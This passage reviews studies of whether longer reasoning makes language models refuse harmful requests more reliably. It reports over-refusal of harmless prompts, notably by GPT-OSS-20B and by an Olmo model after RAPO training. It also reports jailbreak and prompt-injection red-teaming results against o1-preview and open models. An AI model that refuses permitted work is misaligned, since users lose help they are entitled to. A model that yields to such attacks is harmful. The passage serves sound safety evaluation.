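No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. An experiment with only harmful prompts would have made GPT-OSS-20B's greater caution look like better judgement.

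Majority labels can hide real changes. They can also show false ones, since a prompt with a true refusal rate of 50% in both conditions would change its label about half the time by chance. Ri and colleagues checked for this by counting shifts of any size in the refusal rate and by calculating the average shift. Both measures largely supported their conclusion, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

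With 32 answers to each of 2,500 harmful prompts, chance variation between runs contributes a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points to the refusal rate on those prompts. Having too few samples therefore can't explain the small average effects, but large changes in opposite directions on different prompts could, because they would cancel out.

Blocking the closing marker to force the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed attack success and over-refusal little. The experiment added no "Wait", so an inserted word cannot explain the result. But the paper doesn't report how much of the extra text was new reasoning. If the models mostly repeated themselves, the experiment could have missed an effect of additional reasoning.

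### Sentences that seem to change the model's mind

Ri and colleagues investigated whether switching between leaning towards refusal and compliance within a trace affects the answer. They sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one change of stance.

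For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and drew 100 final answers at each point. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate, and the researchers call these changes "performative".

That word is stronger than the test can support. By the power calculation given earlier, two samples of 100 with refusal rates near 50% must differ by about 20 points for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If a sentence moved the refusal rate from 50% to 60%, the test would miss the effect about 70% of the time. The paper doesn't name the test used for individual changes, so these figures assume an ordinary comparison of two proportions.

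The evidence is stronger where the outcome was already locked, which Ri and colleagues define as a refusal rate of at most 5% or at least 95% before the change. The outcome was already locked for 73% to 77% of the changes. If a model refuses in none of 100 answers before a sentence and none of 100 after it, each true refusal rate is probably below 4%, so the sentence probably had very little effect on the immediate answer.

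But a locked outcome can still change. At most 27% of the changes in any model began while the outcome was open, yet 29% of the changes in one model, apparently GPT-OSS-20B, had a significant effect, so at least a few of those must have begun with a locked outcome. In Qwen3-8B, only about 8% of changes had a significant effect, so well over half of those that began with an open outcome had no detected effect. The 20-point limit matters most for this group.

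Labelling errors could raise the "performative" share. The three labelling models gave the same label to only 64.4% of sentences, although they rarely gave three different labels. If they mislabelled a neutral remark as leaning towards compliance, they could record a change of stance that never happened. That false change would usually have no effect on the answer, so it would count as performative.

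Forcing an immediate answer can also miss delayed effects, since a doubt might leave that answer unchanged but lead the model to examine the request more closely over the next ten sentences. Measuring this would require letting the model continue its reasoning from both points. Most of the significant changes do seem genuine, since 87% to 98% moved the answer toward the new stance, whereas chance findings would go in either direction about equally often.

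### How early the decision locks

Ri and colleagues also found that they could often predict the outcome at the start of the trace. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, and its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%. A similar classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than guessing in most of the models.

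This is weaker evidence against the value of reasoning than it may seem. If two runs of the same prompt begin with the same token, the internal state at that token is identical in both, so a probe must make the same prediction for each, even if one run refuses and the other complies. The probe can mainly learn which prompts a model tends to refuse. Its accuracy shows that the prompt predicts the outcome well in this collection of prompts, but reasoning could still matter on the prompts where the outcome varies.

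Yamaguchi and colleagues studied such prompts. For each of two models, they sampled 32 on which different traces led to different decisions but answers from the same trace nearly always agreed. After each sentence of a trace, they had the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning and its answer ten times. This avoids the forced answers in Ri and colleagues' experiment, and the model writes all the text itself.

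In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, variation between runs dropped sharply during the first few sentences, while in GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually over the whole trace. GPT-OSS-20B's later reasoning can therefore still affect whether it refuses such prompts. This is compatible with the model's low continuation variance in the other study, because that study averaged over thousands of prompts, many of them one-sided from the start.

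The choice of prompts guaranteed that the outcome would be nearly fixed by the end of the trace, so only the point at which it became fixed is informative. Ten runs per point can also make an outcome look fixed too soon, because a model that would still refuse 90% of the time will refuse in all ten runs 35% of the time. This could affect individual traces but is unlikely to explain the large difference between the models' averages. The cause of that difference remains unclear because the models differ in both size and training, as Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge. They relied on a single automated grader. They also did not vary reasoning length, so their results show when decisions form but not whether longer reasoning changes them.

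### OpenAI's study of extra computation

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI asked o1-preview and o1-mini to use different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded. On tasks with one clearly correct response, such as a sum with misleading instructions added, extra reasoning often brought the attacks' success rate close to zero.

Results for harmful requests were mixed. The study combined 60 such requests with 35 known attacks and scored each request by the worst tenth of the model's responses. Scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. However, this kind of score can also improve if responses become more consistent, so the average response may not have improved.

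Extra reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that reworded requests after each failure. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which compared each answer with the original harmful request, even though the reworded version might ask only for information that OpenAI's policy allowed. The grader would then count a model that applied the policy correctly as unsafe. This error could hide a benefit of longer reasoning, but Zaremba and colleagues did not report results from a grader that matched the policy.

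In the same study, 40 people tried to break o1-preview's safety rules at five levels of reasoning. They didn't know which level they faced, and the order was random, so they had no reason to try harder at some levels than at others. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the 11.6-attempt difference between the lowest and highest levels would have a standard error of about 5.5 attempts. On that assumption, the difference is just large enough to be significant, but the differences among the middle levels are not.

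Next, the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. But the researchers tested the lowest level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the four higher levels, and the highest level with the 80 that had worked at the four lower ones. If prompts must be stronger to work at higher levels, this design would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Testing the same new prompts at all five levels would avoid the problem.

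Requesting more reasoning made attacks less successful on average. But at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the model used an unusually large amount of computation (the top 5%) than when it used the median amount. This second result doesn't contradict the first, because it compares naturally long traces with ordinary ones, and difficult or confusing prompts could explain the difference.

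### The reply using open models

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* revisited the question with 12 open models and reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. It controlled length by stopping the reasoning and adding "Final Answer:", or by adding "Wait" to make the model continue. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the models refused each of 450 harmful requests.

More reasoning helped models ignore instructions hidden in documents. For example, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from about 35% to 75%. The refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed with the reasoning budget, and Qwen3-8B's stayed around 70%. Zaremba and colleagues had also found that more reasoning had limited benefits for harmful requests.

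The flat result for harmful requests could hide a real effect if "Final Answer:" made refusals less likely at small budgets and longer reasoning reduced them by a similar amount. The study also used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The penalty applies to more tokens as a trace grows, so the sampling conditions change with length. Nobody has tested whether either feature affected these results. Repeating the study with a neutral closing phrase and no repetition penalty would test this.

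The paper does not report the number of runs per prompt. With one answer per prompt and a refusal rate near 70%, an unpaired comparison of two reasoning budgets would have 80% power only if the refusal rates differed by at least about 9 percentage points. Using the same prompts at each budget could lower that threshold, but the comparison could still miss a small effect.

The result was very different when the study graded the reasoning traces instead of the answers, with robustness to harmful requests falling by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. The paper's explanation is similar to the one given earlier for false alarms in long responses, that every extra token is another chance for harmful text to appear. A harmful passage also stays in the trace even if the model later rejects it. The drop matters when users can read the trace, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes the final decision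 less safe.

*SafeChain* graded reasoning traces and answers separately for one set of harmful requests, and found that about 57% of the traces were unsafe but only 37% of the answers were.

### When both less and more reasoning look safer

*SafeChain* also compared four ways of running DeepSeek-R1 models. One inserted an empty trace, one inserted a short thought saying that little reasoning was needed, and one let the model reason as usual. The fourth extended the reasoning by replacing the closing marker, sometimes adding "Wait", until it had made ten replacements or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

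All three interventions made the models safer than the default, and the empty trace worked best. Since both shorter and longer reasoning improved safety, a consistent rise or fall in safety with length can't explain the results. The relationship might be U-shaped, with ordinary lengths the least safe. The interventions may also have improved safety for different reasons, such as the inserted sentence in one condition and the repeated interruptions in another. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it used a different method to produce each length.

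The study's sampled evaluations used five answers to each of 60 prompts from one benchmark and 50 from another. If answers to the same prompt usually agree, a safety rate based on 60 prompts can have a standard error of more than 6 points, so small differences between the interventions would be unreliable.

The grader was Llama Guard, which matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses. That figure may be too high, because the researchers had removed 88 responses that people found hard to classify. The main safety measures also score the trace and the answer together. If the comparison of interventions also scored them together, an empty trace would have an advantage because it contains no text for the grader to mark as unsafe.

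Differences between models may explain some of the conflicting results. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust. This could be why o1-preview benefited on tasks where weaker models might not. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that an internal signal associated with refusal weakened as reasoning about harmful requests grew longer, an effect called refusal dilution.

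### Built-in effort settings

The largest reported benefit comes from a built-in effort setting. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* used harmful aims that the model had to piece together from a text. With GPT-OSS-120B, the average share of safe responses was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. From low to high effort, the share rose from 72% to 92% in the shortest texts and from 12% to 63% in the longest. The low-effort average must include other text lengths or weight the lengths unequally, because a simple average over the study's three main lengths would be at least 28%, even with no safe responses at the middle one.

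The smaller GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern in texts of 16,000 tokens. Its average trace grew from 311 to 3,884 characters between low and high effort, and its share of safe responses rose from 7% to 76%. There were 300 responses at each of the three effort levels. All 900 came from only 100 harmful requests, so they are not fully independent, but a 69-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

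It is less clear that the longer reasoning caused the improvement. The setting also changes the model's instructions, and the researchers say it may affect the style of the response and how readily the model applies its safety policy. They therefore treat it as a diagnostic tool. Their analysis of the traces gives some evidence that reasoning played a role, since the share of responses in which GPT-OSS-20B failed to recognise the harmful aim fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. But a setting that made the model more suspicious would probably have the same effect on its traces.

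The grading rule could also contribute. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. If high effort made some harmful answers vaguer or less complete, they would score 4 and count as safe even though the tested model had not refused. Three other graders agreed closely with one another, which suggests the scores are consistent but doesn't show how many responses scored 4 at each effort level.

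The comparison of effort levels also tests only harmful aims, so it can't detect a rise in over-refusal. This is a particular concern with this family of models because GPT-OSS-20B was the one that refused more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones when Ri and colleagues gave it more reasoning. The two studies agree about the direction of the effect on harmful prompts. Testing matched harmless texts at every effort level would show whether the model gets better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

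An experimenter who requests more reasoning should check that the model produces it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases, GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 tokens whether the request was for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. The software had converted all three requests to the same effort level. In a safety experiment, plotting refusals against the requested budget would then have seemed to show that longer reasoning has no effect.

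Effort levels with the same name or rank may not be comparable between models either. *PowerBench* (2026) tested refusals in eight models with reasoning off and at two effort levels, using 576 requests related to shifting power and 192 control requests. For most models the first level was "low", but for GLM-5.2 it was "high". The researchers detected no difference between American and Chinese models (*p* = 0.13), and warned that a test with four models from each country has little statistical power. Other studies could usefully add the same warning to their null results.

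### A correlation with safety-related reasoning

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, split the reasoning traces of Qwen3-1.7B into sentences, identified those about safety, and compared how much of the trace these made up in refusals and in successful attacks. They did not set or alter the length of the reasoning.

| Prompts | Average trace, in tokens | Safety share in refusals | Safety share in successful attacks | Attack success rate |
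|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 36.8% | 17.6% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, with attacks | 743 | 27.9% | 15.7% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

In every row, refusals contained a larger share of safety-related reasoning. Wei and colleagues conclude that models need more of it to resist complex attacks. They support this with a theorem that the required number of safety-related steps grows at least in proportion to the complexity of the prompt. The theorem depends on a simplified model of how reasoning affects refusal, so it can't show that the correlation is causal.

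The decision could instead determine the share. Suppose a model writes 110 tokens about safety in every trace, and they have no effect on its decision. When it refuses, it stops after 300 tokens, so the safety share is 36.7%. When it complies, it also plans a detailed answer and reaches 625 tokens, so the share is 17.6%. These shares are almost exactly the figures in the first row. Reporting the number of safety-related tokens separately for refusals and successful attacks would help, but establishing the effect of safety reasoning would require adding or removing it on the same prompts.

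Across the rows, attacks succeed more often when traces are longer. This doesn't show that length is harmful either, because the prompts with longer traces are also more complex.

Wei and colleagues trained models to match their safety reasoning to the complexity of the prompt. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 68.7% to 5.6%. But the training also rewarded correct refusals directly, so the gain may not come from the reasoning. When Ri and colleagues applied the method to Olmo-3-7B-Think, attack success fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. Much of that model's improvement could therefore come from refusing more often.

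### The studies compared

In the table, "partly" means the researchers took some steps against an error but did not rule it out. "Not controlled" means the error was possible, whether or not it occurred. The last column covers grader errors that vary with reasoning length. None of the studies reports separate grader error rates for short and long reasoning, so "partly" in that column refers to other precautions, such as using several graders or comparing a grader's judgments with people's.

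| Study | Changes besides length | Inserted text | Models noticing edits | Sampling error | Grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Partly | Controlled when extending traces | Unreported | Controlled for averages, not for single changes of stance | Partly |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Length not varied | Controlled | Does not apply | Partly | Unreported |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Unreported | Does not apply | Does not apply | Partly | Partly |
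| *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* | Not controlled | Not controlled | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| *SafeChain* | Not controlled | Not controlled | Unreported | Partly | Partly |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | Not controlled | Does not apply | Does not apply | Too small to explain the result | Partly |
| Wei and colleagues | Not controlled | Does not apply | Does not apply | Unreported | Unreported |
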